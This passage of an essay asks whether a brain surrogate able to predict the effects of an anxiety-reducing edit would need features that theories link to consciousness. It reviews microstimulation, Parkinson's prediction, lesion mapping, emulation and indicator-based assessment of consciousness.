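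Experiments on monkeys allow a firmer check. *Predicting the effect of micro-stimulation on macaque prefrontal activity* reports a statistical measure of how strongly one cluster of neurons drives another, calculated from resting activity alone. The researchers then stimulated the prefrontal cortex of two alert monkeys with small currents. In both animals, the resting measure was larger between clusters where stimulating one had a significant effect on the other. Recordings of an undisturbed system cannot in general determine how it will respond to a disturbance, as the two-state example showed, but here they gave useful information about where the effects of a small stimulation would spread.

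Mehrer, Lonnqvist and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Guided Microstimulation Steers Primate Visual Behavior*, went on to predict behaviour in two macaques that had grids of electrodes in the inferior temporal cortex, a region involved in recognising objects. The monkeys saw a picture and then chose which of two alternatives it matched. The surrogate was a feedforward image-recognition network whose units lie on a flat sheet, with neighbouring units trained to respond alike, as neighbouring neurons do in the cortex. The researchers showed the same 4,000 images to the network and the monkeys, and used the responses to find the position on the sheet that best matched each electrode grid.

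They modelled a current by adding activity to the units near the simulated electrode:

Δr(d) = min(r₀ + γf, r_max) · exp(−d/λ)

Here Δr(d) is the added activity at distance d from the electrode, r₀ is a baseline firing rate of 30 spikes per second, f is the pulse rate, and γ sets how much each extra pulse adds. The ceiling r_max is 200 spikes per second. λ sets how far the effect reaches and increases with the current. The researchers simulated many combinations of electrode and pictures, then tested the combinations with the largest predicted shift in choices on the monkeys.

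In the first experiment, the correlation between the predicted and observed shifts was 0.53, so the predictions accounted for a little over a quarter of the variation. But the monkeys' choices did not shift significantly overall. The second experiment used more candidate sites and only one monkey, because the other's implant had deteriorated. Stimulation did shift that monkey's choices in the intended direction, but the correlation between the predicted and observed shifts was 0.09, which is indistinguishable from zero. Mehrer and colleagues say that the model tended to overestimate the effects, and that they had no time to test whether randomly chosen sites would have worked as well.

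A surrogate model has predicted the size of a behavioural effect in a living primate once, moderately well, and failed on the next attempt. The behaviour was a choice between pictures, and the intervention was a short pulse of current rather than a lasting edit.

### Predicting who will benefit from a treatment

The best-tested predictions in people concern Parkinson's disease. Deep brain stimulation delivers continuous current through surgically implanted electrodes, but 30–40% of carefully selected patients gain little from it. Temporal interference stimulation reaches deep regions without surgery by crossing several high-frequency currents applied from outside the head. In *Predicting Neuromodulation Outcome for Parkinson's Disease with Generative Virtual Brain Model*, Du, Li and colleagues (2026) used a scan taken beforehand to try to predict who would respond to each treatment.

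They first trained a model to forecast resting fMRI signals in 2,707 people, some healthy and some with various disorders. They then adjusted it to each of 106 patients, 55 of whom had the surgery and 51 the external stimulation. The individual models closely reproduced the patients' own patterns of connectivity, with an average correlation of 0.935. Next, they measured region by region how far each patient's simulated activity departed from that of a healthy brain, and trained a classifier on these departures and the known results of treatment.

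A common measure of such a classifier is the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen responder above a randomly chosen non-responder. Guessing gives 0.5. In patients held out of training, Du and colleagues' model reached 0.87 for surgery and 0.82 for external stimulation. For surgery, it classified 84% of patients correctly, whereas predicting that everyone would respond would have been right for 56%. It was less good at predicting how much patients improved. Its scores accounted for about 31% of the variation after surgery and 9% after external stimulation.

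Du and colleagues also applied the model for external stimulation to 14 patients at another hospital, and it classified 70% of them correctly. Finally, they made predictions for 11 new patients before treatment and compared them with the results afterwards. Of these predictions, 82% were right, although with so few patients each error changes the figure by nine percentage points. Clinicians would want this last kind of test because it checks predictions made in advance for individual patients.

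The success depends on two conditions that the anxiety edit does not meet. The outcome was a score on a standard movement examination, not a mood or an attitude to risk, and the classifier learned from dozens of people who had already had the same treatment. Du and colleagues' model picks out patients who resemble earlier patients who did well, without simulating the current or its effects, so it cannot predict the results of an edit that nobody has had.

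Psychiatric surgery has been slower to produce data of this kind. In *Psychiatric neurosurgery and the Theory of Mind network*, López-Valdés, Arellano-Mata and colleagues (2026) review the field and judge the evidence too weak to predict benefit for an individual patient. Most of it comes from small studies without a comparison group, and definitions of success vary between studies. Randomised trials exist, particularly for obsessive-compulsive disorder, but they are modest in size and often have incomplete long-term follow-up.

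### Evidence from brain injuries

Brain injuries are unplanned, permanent edits, and injured patients provide the most direct human evidence about changes to values. Damage to the orbitofrontal cortex and the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, neighbouring areas low in the front of the brain, has the best-known effects. According to López-Valdés and colleagues, it consistently makes people indifferent, blunts their emotional responses, and impairs their social judgement and self-control. They also describe the ventromedial area as central to moral judgement and to a person's attachment to social norms. In some situations another frontal area, the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, suppresses these emotional influences and favours a more detached weighing of costs and benefits.

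Surgeons produced similar changes deliberately, or at least knowingly, in the mid-twentieth century. Patients who had lobotomies often became apathetic and disinhibited and had trouble planning. Current procedures are far more precise, but some of their targets lie close to regions that people use to understand what others think and feel. López-Valdés and colleagues list a change in empathy for others' pain as a theoretical risk of cutting part of the anterior cingulate cortex to treat anxious and obsessive symptoms, but they don't estimate how often it happens.

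This evidence allows rough predictions about the direction of a change. Serious damage to the ventromedial area is likely to make a person care less about how their conduct affects others, but the clinic cannot use this evidence to predict how a particular woman would answer a particular moral question after a subtler change elsewhere in the brain.

Miller, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Lesion network mapping of focal injury-related aggression*, searched the medical literature for people who became aggressive or irritable after an injury to a specific part of the brain. They found 61 cases with usable images. The injuries were in many different places, and no region was damaged in a majority of patients, so the researchers asked whether the damaged places belonged to common networks. They traced each injury onto a standard brain and used scans of 1,000 healthy young adults to find the regions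 whose activity normally rises and falls with that of the damaged area.

The injuries fell into two groups. In the first, the damaged spots were linked to the anterior cingulate cortex, the anterior insula and parts of the basal ganglia, which help to start and stop actions. In the second, they were linked to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, the hippocampus and the amygdala. Miller and colleagues suggest that aggression arises from disturbed motivation in the first group and weakened inhibition in the second. Case reports recorded a crime for 5 of the 14 patients in the first group and 25 of the 47 in the second.

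The clinic's edit targets the insula and the amygdala, one from each pattern. But the clinic could not estimate the woman's risk from this study, because the study included only patients who became aggressive or committed a violent crime. The clinic would also need to know how many people with similar injuries did not change. The difference in crime between the groups could also be due to chance in samples of this size, and 29 of the 61 patients had already appeared in an earlier study of crime after brain injury. The case descriptions showed no consistent difference between the groups in remorse, empathy or impulsiveness.

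### A critique of lesion network mapping

A more basic objection concerns the method itself. In *Investigating the methodological foundation of lesion network mapping*, van den Heuvel, Libedinsky and colleagues (2026) noticed that published maps for very different conditions, such as addiction, migraine and post-traumatic stress disorder, looked much the same. They showed that the whole procedure reduces to one line of arithmetic:

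map = Σ (M × C)

M is a table with one row for each patient, marking the regions that the injury damaged. C is the table of normal connectivity between every pair of regions, which is the same in every study that uses the same healthy volunteers. Multiplying M by C selects the rows of C for the damaged regions, and the sum adds those rows together. Only the choice of rows varies from one disorder to another.

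A small example shows why this causes trouble. Suppose a brain has a hub and four other regions, numbered 1 to 4. The hub's activity correlates at 0.6 with each of the others, which correlate at 0.1 with one another. Two patients with aggression have injuries in regions 1 and 2, and two patients with migraine have injuries in regions 3 and 4. Each map scores a region by adding its correlations with the injured regions. On the aggression map, the hub scores 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2, while regions 3 and 4 score 0.2 each. On the migraine map, the hub again scores 1.2, while regions 1 and 2 score 0.2 each. Both maps therefore highlight the hub, although the two groups have no injured region in common and no patient has an injury in the hub.

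Van den Heuvel and colleagues found this pattern in real data when they re-analysed 102 maps from 72 studies. The insula, the anterior cingulate cortex and parts of the frontal cortex appeared in as many as 74% of the maps. When the researchers simulated injuries at random locations in the brain, the results typically resembled the published maps closely. Of the 78 maps with enough data to compare real injuries with random ones, 70 did not differ significantly from the random results, even by a lenient standard.

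Their survey covered work published up to 2025 and so does not include Miller and colleagues' paper, but the objection applies to that paper too. Miller and colleagues compared their cases with 716 injuries that had caused other symptoms. Van den Heuvel and colleagues argue that this standard safeguard adds little, because a large mixed collection of injuries converges on the general features of C too. They also show that injuries concentrated in one part of the brain tend to reproduce whichever normal network they fall in. Miller and colleagues note that their first pattern overlaps with the salience network and their second with the default mode network, both well known from healthy people at rest. The two patterns may therefore mostly describe the normal layout of the brain around the injuries, rather than anything specific to aggression. The insula's presence in the first pattern is especially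 weak evidence, because the insula often appears in maps of unrelated conditions.

The critique doesn't change the fact that these patients became aggressive after their injuries, and the evidence for the effects of ventromedial damage comes from clinical observation that doesn't depend on network maps. Van den Heuvel and colleagues also distinguish the method from the theory behind it, and still think it is worth studying how disturbed circuits produce symptoms. They recommend returning to older techniques that link the location of damage directly to symptoms, and combining real injuries with computer simulations. But the clinic loses a map it might have used to steer the edit away from circuits involved in aggression.

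### How far whole-brain emulation has come

An emulation would be the most direct way to try an edit. The online summary *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) sets a minimum standard, under which an emulation of a whole brain should include at least 95% of its neurons, use an accurate map of its synapses, distinguish types of cell, and run on the timescale of individual spikes.

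Nobody has yet recorded an entire brain in any species at the level of single neurons. The best recordings cover about 80% of a larval zebrafish's brain and about half of the 300 or so neurons in the worm *C. elegans*, usually too slowly to catch each spike. Complete wiring maps exist only for small animals. The largest piece of human brain mapped at the level of synapses is about one cubic millimetre, or 0.00007% of the whole. Running a human-scale model would take roughly 1 to 3 petabytes of memory, and the supercomputer runs so far have been feasibility tests. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on brain emulation.

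Tests of how well brain models predict behaviour have been modest. Models of the worm reproduce basic behaviours, and models built on the fruit fly's wiring predict which neurons and circuits take part in feeding and grooming. Emulation of mouse and human brains is still at the proof-of-concept stage.

In September 2026, *5 amazing visuals show how the male fruit fly’s brain map* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) presented a map of the male's brain and central nervous system, made by the Janelia research campus with Google and other partners. In November, Janelia researchers showed a model that joins such a map to a digital body. They linked each of the fly's 96 leg muscles to the neurons that contract it, and linked thousands of bristles and other sensors to their neurons, according to *科学家利用大脑图谱预测虚拟果蝇运动* (许, 2026), a report for a Chinese science newspaper. When they prompted the digital fly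 to turn, a group of neurons running from the brain to the nerve cord became active in a pattern like the one in live flies. Activating the same neurons while the digital fly walked made it turn left or right.

That is a virtual intervention with a behavioural result, but lifelike movement is weak evidence that a model works like the animal. In *The digital sphinx*, Tuthill and three colleagues (2026) connected a worm's wiring map to a simulated fly body and trained an artificial network to translate the worm's motor signals into leg movements. The simulated fly walked much like a real one, even though worms have no legs, because the training supplied whatever the wiring lacked. The Janelia model's match with neural recordings is therefore better evidence that it works like the animal than its gait is.

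The same caution applies to the demonstrations that spread online after the release of the male map, in which fly brains appeared to play video games or trade cryptocurrency. In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, Mineault (2026) concluded that nobody has uploaded a fly. Mineault checked the code where it was available and found that most of the demonstrations did not run a full loop from sensation to movement. The Beat Saber fly had learned one music track, could not play others and made little use of what it saw.

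### Which outcomes have a working surrogate

The table sets out what surrogates have predicted in monkeys and people, and whether anyone compared the prediction with a real intervention.

| Outcome | Surrogate | Comparison with a real intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Spread of a pulse between brain areas | Networks or statistics based on resting activity | Yes, for neural activity only |
| Choice between two pictures | Feedforward network (Mehrer and colleagues) | Yes, with a correlation of 0.53 in one experiment and 0.09 in the next |
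| Improvement in movement after stimulation | Model of each patient's resting activity plus a classifier (Du and colleagues) | Yes, including 11 patients assessed in advance |
| Amygdala response and reaction time after an edit | Recurrent network (Takahashi and colleagues) | No |
| Aggression after an injury | Maps of normal connectivity (Miller and colleagues) | The maps start from real injuries, but nobody has used them to forecast new cases |
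| Values and considered moral judgement | None | None |
| Any effect on a person of an edit nobody has tried | None | None |

Coarse and statistical models have had some success with the easier clinical questions, such as where a disturbance will spread and whether a familiar treatment is likely to help. They are less reliable about the size of the effect, and none has predicted an unexpected side effect.

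Under premise 1, no existing surrogate is informative about the woman's judgement, so the clinic does not yet have to choose between a useful surrogate and a harmless one. The feedforward network that predicted the monkeys' choices had no recurrence, and none of these models was built to represent itself, but premise 2 remains untested because it concerns mood, values and judgement, where there are no successful predictions to examine.

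The gap may be partly due to a lack of data, so it doesn't show that only a full emulation could fill it. Du and colleagues needed scans and outcomes from 106 patients, and there seems to be no comparable collection that pairs brain scans before a psychiatric operation with tests of moral judgement afterwards. If surgeons gave every patient the same moral dilemmas that the lorazepam volunteers answered, before and after the operation, a fairly simple model might learn to predict whose answers would change.

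To predict how a new edit will affect the first person to have it, a model would still need to represent some of the mechanism, but perhaps much less than a whole brain. Researchers could, for example, combine a detailed model of how the amygdala responds to stronger inhibition with a statistical model of how a weaker amygdala response affects people's choices. Nobody has shown whether this would work for moral judgement.

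## Whether the features needed for prediction are the ones linked to consciousness

Integration, recurrence and a self-model appear in premise 2 as requirements for prediction and in premise 3 as grounds for suspecting consciousness. The argument works only if these words mean the same thing in both premises, but theories of consciousness use them in narrow, technical senses. A surrogate might need some kind of feedback to predict the woman's anxiety, but not a kind that any theory links to consciousness.

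### Indicators and how much they count for

*Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence* (Butlin, Long and colleagues, 2023) contains the best-known list of features linked to consciousness. It draws on scientific theories to list fourteen indicators that an assessor could look for in a machine. The paper adopts computational functionalism as a working hypothesis, the view that carrying out the right computations is enough for consciousness, whatever the system is made of.

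Butlin, Long and their colleagues claim only that a system with more of the indicators is a better candidate for consciousness. They do not treat any indicator as proof or endorse any combination as sufficient. How much an indicator counts depends on how closely the system's processing resembles what the theory describes, how good the evidence for the theory is, and how likely functionalism is to be true. Butlin and Long took the same approach in a later paper with other colleagues, *Identifying indicators of consciousness in AI systems* (2025), where indicators "inform credences", or degrees of belief.

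Koch (2026), in *Calibration and transfer in indicator-based assessments of artificial consciousness*, writes the rule as a formula:

P(C | I) / P(¬C | I) = [P(C) / P(¬C)] × [P(I | C) / P(I | ¬C)]

C means that the system is conscious, ¬C that it is not, and I that it has the indicator. Finding the indicator multiplies the odds that the system is conscious by how many times more often conscious systems have the indicator than other systems do.

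Suppose an assessor initially gives a surrogate a 1% chance of being conscious and thinks each indicator is twice as common in conscious systems as in others. Finding five independent indicators would multiply the odds by 32 and raise the probability to about 24%. But some indicators entail others. For example, a system that broadcasts information to all its parts must be recurrent, so an assessor who already knows about the broadcast learns nothing more from the recurrence. If two of the five indicators followed from the other three, the probability would be only about 7%.

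These numbers are invented, and Koch's main point is that nobody could replace them with measured ones. Measuring them would require artificial systems already known to be conscious or not. Evidence from humans and animals is not enough, because it doesn't show that an indicator means the same thing in a machine as in a brain.

The results therefore depend heavily on assumptions. In *From cacophony to hierarchy*, Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026) built a model that combines indicators with degrees of confidence in different kinds of theory. It gave current language models a probability of consciousness from below 0.01 to roughly 0.8, depending on the assumptions used. People who agree on every fact about a surrogate could still disagree about whether it has the "substantial chance" of consciousness mentioned in Premise 3.

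### Recurrence

When the woman is anxious, her racing heart alarms her, and the alarm makes it race faster. A bad morning also makes her afternoon worse. A surrogate for her mood therefore needs some way for the past to affect the present, and neural networks usually do this through recurrence.

The neuroscientist Victor Lamme's recurrent processing theory is mainly a theory of vision. Signals from the eyes first sweep forward through the visual areas, which extract features of the scene. Lamme holds that this sweep is unconscious. If the stimulus is strong or important enough, later areas send signals back to earlier ones, and in his view this exchange produces a conscious view of an organised scene, with objects standing out from their background. Part of the evidence comes from masking experiments, in which a second image follows a brief first one so closely that people never consciously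 see the first. The first image can still influence what they do next, so the brain must have processed it to some extent.

Butlin and colleagues distinguish two kinds of recurrence. In implementational recurrence, which occurs in brains, individual neurons receive signals that their own earlier activity has influenced. In algorithmic recurrence, a computer gets the same results without a physical loop by running a chain of identical layers, each applying the same operation to the previous layer's output. Lamme told them that his theory could be read as requiring only algorithmic recurrence, and they used that kind as their indicator.

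A toy model of mood shows how little of this prediction strictly requires. Suppose a person's mood each day is 0.8 times the previous day's mood plus the effect of the day's events, starting from zero. A happy event worth 1 on Monday, with nothing afterwards, gives a mood of 1 on Monday, 0.8 on Tuesday and 0.64 on Wednesday. A device could compute this with a physical loop. A program could run the same step three times in a row, which is algorithmic recurrence. But a modeller could also write Wednesday's mood directly:

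Wednesday's mood = 0.64 × Monday's events + 0.8 × Tuesday's events + Wednesday's events

This formula has no loop or repeated step, and it always gives the same answer as the other two methods. A model must take account of the past to predict mood, but it doesn't need to be recurrent in either sense.

Keeping the repeated step makes edits easier to model. If an edit reduces the carry-over from 0.8 to 0.5, a modeller changes one number in the recurrent version. In the direct formula, the modeller has to change both coefficients, to 0.25 and 0.5, and has to know how they depend on the carry-over. With many interacting quantities and no simple formula, the recurrent version would be much easier to edit correctly.

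A brain model that follows a mood over several days is likely to have algorithmic recurrence, which is also linked to consciousness. Butlin and colleagues argue that a being could not experience change, such as the progress of a bird's song, unless information about the past influenced its present processing, and they see this as a further reason to count algorithmic recurrence as an indicator of consciousness. But it is weak evidence. They say that many AI systems already have algorithmic recurrence, and that it may be necessary for consciousness without making consciousness much more likely on its own.

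Suppose a thermostat turns the heating on below 19°C and off above 21°C. At 20°C, whether the heating is on depends on whether it was on a moment ago, so the device's past state affects its present one. The thermostat also controls the temperature it senses. Hardly anyone thinks these features make it a candidate for consciousness. Chandaria and colleagues use a thermostat to check that their model does not give absurd results, and the model passes.

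The coarse whole-brain models that researchers use to plan brain stimulation are a less obvious case. They may have a few hundred nodes, each representing a brain region, with connections running in both directions. In a model with 400 nodes, each node stands for about 215 million neurons on average. Such a model is clearly recurrent, but its loops link the average activity of whole regions, and it usually has no image to organise into objects and background. Butlin and colleagues' second indicator from Lamme's theory is the production of organised, integrated perceptual representations, and a coarse model of mood can work without these.

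On some readings of Lamme's theory, a computer model would also provide little or no evidence of consciousness. Some of his arguments suggest that recurrent processing matters because it triggers biological events, such as the release of neurotransmitters that help synapses change. If so, software could not meet the condition. The theory may also apply only to vision, in which case it implies nothing about whether a model of mood feels anything.

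### Integration

To show the side effect the clinic worries about, a surrogate needs parts that affect one another. If it modelled fear and moral judgement as separate units, an edit to one could never disturb the other.

Neuroscientists already predict many simple choices with evidence-accumulation models, which add up evidence for each option until one total reaches a threshold. Svet and Perera Molligoda Arachchige (2026) note in *Beyond Cortical Signatures* that these models reproduce both the accuracy of people's choices and the spread of their reaction times. A modeller could add an "anxiety" variable that raises or lowers the threshold, so that fear influences the model's choices. The model would be integrated in the sense that its parts interact, but few researchers would count that as evidence of consciousness.

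Global workspace theory involves a more demanding kind of integration. Bernard Baars introduced it in 1988, and Stanislas Dehaene and colleagues later developed a version in terms of brain networks. The theory holds that the mind contains many specialised systems, called modules, which work in parallel and mostly unconsciously on tasks such as recognising faces or recalling events. The modules share a workspace that can hold only a little information at a time, so their contents compete for entry. Whatever gets in becomes available to every module, and according to the theory this broadcast makes it conscious. In Dehaene's version, a successful signal sets off a sudden, widespread burst of activity called ignition.

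Butlin and colleagues divide the theory into four indicators, each building on the last. The system must have several modules that can work in parallel. It must also have a workspace with limited capacity and a mechanism that selects what enters it. The contents of the workspace must be available to all the modules, including those that handle input. Finally, what the system selects must depend on its current state, so that it can consult one module after another during a complex task. Their example is planning a dinner party, which involves checking the fridge, remembering earlier meals and imagining how the guests will get on.

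The woman's considered judgement works in much the same way. To decide whether to expose strangers to a risk, she might recall a past accident, imagine the people affected, listen to a friend's objection and then revise her first answer. A surrogate that must respond to unanticipated arguments needs some way for any of these to influence any other. It may even need the limited capacity. Persistent worry plausibly crowds out her other thoughts, and if the edit helps by leaving more room for them, a surrogate without that limit would miss part of the effect.

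Here the features needed for prediction are close to those that global workspace theory links to consciousness, but nobody knows how close they must be for a system to be conscious. Butlin and colleagues note that the theory leaves open which modules must share the workspace, how similar the process must be to ignition in a human brain, and what to say about a system that has several workspaces or connects only some of its modules. *Illuminating consciousness* treats it primarily as a theory of access, meaning how information becomes available for reasoning and report, and less as an account of why that availability should feel like anything. Butlin and colleagues instead read it as a theory of experience, partly because access and experience may coincide.

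"Integration" has another meaning in integrated information theory, which Giulio Tononi proposed. According to the theory, consciousness is a system's power to affect itself as a whole, measured by φ, or integrated information. Roughly, φ is calculated by finding the division of the system into parts that least changes how its present state constrains its past and future states, and then measuring that change. If a system can be divided with no change, its φ is zero. When several overlapping sets of elements have some φ, only the set with the most is conscious.

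Integration in Tononi's sense belongs to a physical system, and a model of that system need not share it. Suppose a surrogate predicts the spread of an edit using a stored correlation of 0.6 between activity in the amygdala and the insula. The number describes two connected regions of the woman's brain, but the parts of the computer that store it need not be connected in the same way. A model can therefore represent an integrated brain accurately without being integrated itself. Butlin and colleagues left Tononi's theory off their list of indicators of consciousness because, on its standard interpretation, running the right algorithm does not make a system conscious.

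Under a looser version, called weak integrated information theory, measures of integration may track differences between states such as wakefulness, sleep and coma. This version is not an account of what consciousness is. Butlin and colleagues note that it does not yet include a specific measure or a way to interpret the result in an artificial system.

### Self-models

To predict whether the woman would still recognise her own standards after the edit, a surrogate needs information about how she sees herself, such as that she considers herself careful and would be ashamed to endanger a child. Several theories of consciousness also require self-representation, but they differ about what the system must represent.

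Higher-order theories hold that a mental state is conscious only if the person is in some way aware of being in it. On these theories, seeing a red apple involves a representation of the apple, and seeing it consciously also requires a representation of that representation. Butlin and colleagues concentrate on a recent version, perceptual reality monitoring theory, which the neuroscientist Hakwan Lau and others defend. It holds that a mechanism in the brain distinguishes perceptual activity that reflects the world from noise or imagination, and that people consciously see what the mechanism classifies as reliable.

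One source of support is a 2006 experiment by Lau and Richard Passingham, who found two masking conditions in which people identified shapes equally well but differed in how often they reported seeing them. Higher-order theorists conclude that awareness can change while performance stays the same. This makes it hard to infer consciousness from a surrogate's accuracy, since a model that matched these people's performance exactly would match it in both conditions, even though their reports of seeing the shapes differed.

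Reality monitoring has little to do with the woman's standards. A system could judge whether a faint shape was real without knowing anything about its own character, and a detailed account of someone's character could contain nothing about how reliable their eyesight is. Both are self-representations, but a surrogate that needs one doesn't necessarily need the other.

Michael Graziano's attention schema theory comes somewhat closer. It holds that the brain keeps a simplified model of its own attention, much as it keeps a model of the body to help control movement, and that awareness seems mysterious to people because this model leaves out how attention works. Anxiety draws attention towards possible threats, and people often manage it by noticing that they are worrying and turning to something else. To predict how well the woman would do this after the edit, a surrogate would need to represent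 her attention and her control over it. Butlin and colleagues' indicator, however, requires a model that represents the system's own attention and helps to control it.

The philosopher Thomas Metzinger's self-model theory best fits the clinic's question. In *Being No One* (2003), he argues that nobody has a self in the sense of an inner thing. The brain builds a model of the world that includes a model of the whole organism, with its body, feelings, thoughts and relations to other people. The organism cannot recognise this self-model as a model. Metzinger calls this transparency, because we look through the model as if through a clean window. In his view, this produces the experience of being someone. The woman's picture of herself as careful would be part of such a model.

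But the theory mainly explains the first-person point of view. Metzinger allows for conscious states that involve no sense of self, so a self-model is not necessary for consciousness. The theory also requires the self-model to be transparent, which prediction doesn't obviously require. A surrogate could predict what the woman would say about herself even if it represented its picture of her as a model.

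Three versions of the surrogate show how much depends on how it uses the information. In the simplest, the clinic has a file that records the woman's beliefs about herself but does nothing with them. In the second, a program uses the file to predict how she would answer new questions. Her self-image now affects the output, but it is still an image of her, and the program does not use it to monitor or regulate itself. The third is a detailed emulation. When the emulated woman notices that she has been careless, she feels something that functions as guilt and takes more care the next time. Her self-model is about the system that uses it, and changing the model changes how that system behaves.

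*Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (2026), which describes another attempt to combine theories and evidence into a probability, defines a self-model as something that guides "internal state monitoring, behavioral regulation, and adaptive responses to changing conditions". Only the third version fits this definition. Predicting the woman's considered judgement gives modellers some reason to move towards that version, because how she sees herself and what she does affect each other, and a static file can't track that process for long.

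Even the third version doesn't settle whether the system is conscious. *Can artificial systems become conscious?* raises the possibility that consciousness is not fully a matter of computation, in which case a system could have a detailed self-model without subjective experience.

### Weighing competing goals

Premise 2 omits the feature that best connects prediction with consciousness, which is the ability to represent several goals that can conflict and to change their relative importance as circumstances change. The surrogate needs this ability, and not just a record of the woman's past choices, because the clinic wants to know how she would trade her own comfort against the safety of others, and how that trade-off would change if she became less afraid.

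Several accounts of consciousness give this capacity a role. Butlin and colleagues' agency indicator describes a system that learns from feedback and pursues goals, especially one that responds flexibly to competing goals. Reality monitoring theory requires the monitoring mechanism to feed a general system for forming beliefs and choosing actions, in which any belief can in principle bear on any other. Simona Ginsburg and Eva Jablonka, who study the evolution of consciousness, list a flexible value system that can revalue things and weigh needs as one of its hallmarks. The neuroscientist Björn Merker places the core of experience in midbrain structures that combine a model of the animal in its surroundings with its current needs.

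Chandaria and colleagues argue that the indicators of consciousness overlap closely with the features that general intelligence requires, though they call this the most speculative part of their work. The woman's judgement about an unfamiliar risk draws on general intelligence, so a surrogate that reproduced that judgement might acquire several indicators at once without its makers intending it.

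But weighing goals is not enough to show consciousness. Svet and Perera Molligoda Arachchige describe how the basal ganglia choose between competing actions by releasing one and suppressing the rest, which can happen without conscious access. They also separate integrated regulation from felt emotion. An animal or a person can respond defensively to a threat, with heart, muscles and attention adjusting together, but this response does not show that they feel afraid. This matters for mood in particular, because a surrogate might predict every behavioural sign of the woman's anxiety by modelling regulation alone.

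### Surrogates as mimics

Indicators are supposed to be better evidence of consciousness than behaviour, because designers can train a machine to behave like a person even if it works quite differently. Schwitzgebel and Pober (2026) build on this point in *The Copernican Argument for Alien Consciousness; The Mimicry Argument Against Robot Consciousness*. They argue that if a robot shows outward signs of consciousness because its makers copied them from conscious beings, the copying may explain those signs without our having to suppose that the robot is conscious.

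A brain surrogate is a mimic almost by definition, since its makers adjust it until it matches a person. They may also fit it to recordings of brain activity, which extends the problem of mimicry from behaviour to apparent signs of internal processing. Suppose the woman's recordings show ignition whenever she notices a threatening face, and a model learns to predict those recordings. Its output will contain a burst of simulated activity across many regions, but that burst is a prediction about her brain. To find out whether the model has a workspace of its own, an assessor would have to examine how information moves through the model while it produces the prediction.

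*Consciousness indicators, mimicry, and internal variants* (Butlin, Bayne and colleagues, 2026) discusses how mimicry affects the indicators. The underlying problem was already apparent in the 2023 report. A phrase such as "global broadcast" fits many mechanisms, some close to those in the human brain and some much simpler, and experiments on humans do not show how much a mechanism can differ from the human one before consciousness is lost. A surrogate might therefore fit the wording of an indicator without this being evidence of experience.

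### How far experiments support the theories

The indicators can only be as good as the theories behind them. *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025) tested two of the leading theories against each other. Supporters of each theory agreed in advance on predictions and on what would count as failure, and neutral teams collected and analysed the data.

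The 256 participants looked at faces, objects, letters and meaningless letter-like shapes, each shown for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds and from different angles. They had to spot a few target images, which made some of the other images relevant to the task and others irrelevant. The researchers recorded brain activity with fMRI in 120 people, with magnetic sensors outside the head in 102, and with implanted electrodes in 34 epilepsy patients.

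They first asked where the brain holds information about what a person sees. Integrated information theory places it at the back of the cortex, while the workspace theory requires the prefrontal cortex to be involved. A computer using recordings from the implanted electrodes could tell faces from objects with over 95% accuracy from activity at the back, and about 70% from prefrontal activity. It could also use activity at the back, but not prefrontal activity, to tell which way a face was turned. Participants could plainly see which way the faces were turned, so this is a problem for the claim that the prefrontal cortex broadcasts everything people are conscious of.

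The second question was what happens in the brain while an image stays on the screen. Integrated information theory predicted that activity at the back of the cortex would last as long as the image, and 25 of 657 electrodes there showed this. But information about the direction of a face faded after half a second, even when the face was still visible. Workspace theory predicted two bursts of prefrontal activity, one when the image appeared and one when it disappeared. In the main analysis, none of the 655 prefrontal electrodes showed both.

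The third question was how regions communicate. Integrated information theory predicted sustained synchrony within the back of the cortex, but the researchers found only brief synchrony. They regard this as the most direct challenge to the theory, although only 12 electrodes were in the relevant early visual areas. Workspace theory predicted a link between visual and prefrontal areas. The planned analysis did not find this link, but an exploratory analysis did.

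The experiment by Ferrante and colleagues challenged both theories but refuted neither. It tested where and when the relevant activity should appear in a human brain, because the theories' mathematical and computational cores are hard to test directly. A supporter could change the proposed location and keep the core. Software has no prefrontal cortex, so the clinic's question about a software surrogate concerns the core. The experiment therefore does little to show whether broadcast or high φ would make a surrogate conscious.

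There is even less evidence on emotion. Svet and Perera Molligoda Arachchige examined 57 experiments from 30 publications that tested theories of consciousness. None used emotionally positive or negative content by their standard criteria, though six did by the most permissive ones. The gap is large, although they chose the studies for relevance and did not attempt a complete survey. The theories rest largely on experiments about whether people see a shape or a face, but premise 3 applies them to systems that model anxiety and moral concern.

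More tests are coming. *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments on the same two theories in monkeys and mice. *The role of active inference in conscious awareness* (Robinson, Corcoran and colleagues, 2025) describes part of a separate comparison between integrated information theory and two other theories. It tests whether an image that has vanished from awareness returns sooner when people move their eyes towards it than when they keep their gaze still. These experiments also concern perception.

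### Where the overlap is real

The table compares what the clinic's surrogate would need with what each theory requires.

| Feature | What prediction needs | What the theory requires | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrence | Moods that depend on earlier moods | Recurrent processing theory: later visual stages feeding back to earlier ones to organise a scene | Real only for the weakest version, which many simple systems meet |
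| Integration | Edits whose effects spread between functions | Global workspace theory: modules sharing a limited workspace | Close for considered judgement, loose for mood |
| Integration | The same | Integrated information theory: a physical system that cannot be divided without loss | One word for two things |
| Self-model | Her view of her own character and standards | Higher-order theories: monitoring of one's own mental states, such as perceptions | One word for two things |
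| Self-model | How she notices and redirects her worry | Attention schema theory: a model that helps to control one's own attention | Partial |
| Self-model | Her view of herself, and its effect on her conduct | Metzinger: a model of the whole person that the system cannot recognise as a model | Close if the surrogate uses the model as its own |
| Competing goals (not in premise 2) | How she trades her comfort against others' safety | Agency indicators: flexible response to conflicting goals | Close |

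The step from premise 2 to premise 3 is weak when the clinic asks only whether the edit will lower the woman's anxiety, and by how much. A model with a carry-over term and a few connected variables might answer that with almost none of the features the theories describe. The step is much stronger when the clinic asks what her considered judgement would be, because the surrogate then has to combine memories, arguments and conflicting goals and track how her view of herself changes in response.

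Premise 2 would be easier to defend if, instead of using the three broad words, it required information that any part of the system can use, goals the system can reweigh, and a self-model that helps govern the system it describes. It would still need an argument that a surrogate must have these capacities itself, because the clinic needs the answers the woman would reach by using them, and a model might compute those answers another way.

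## Whether a model can predict a brain without working like one

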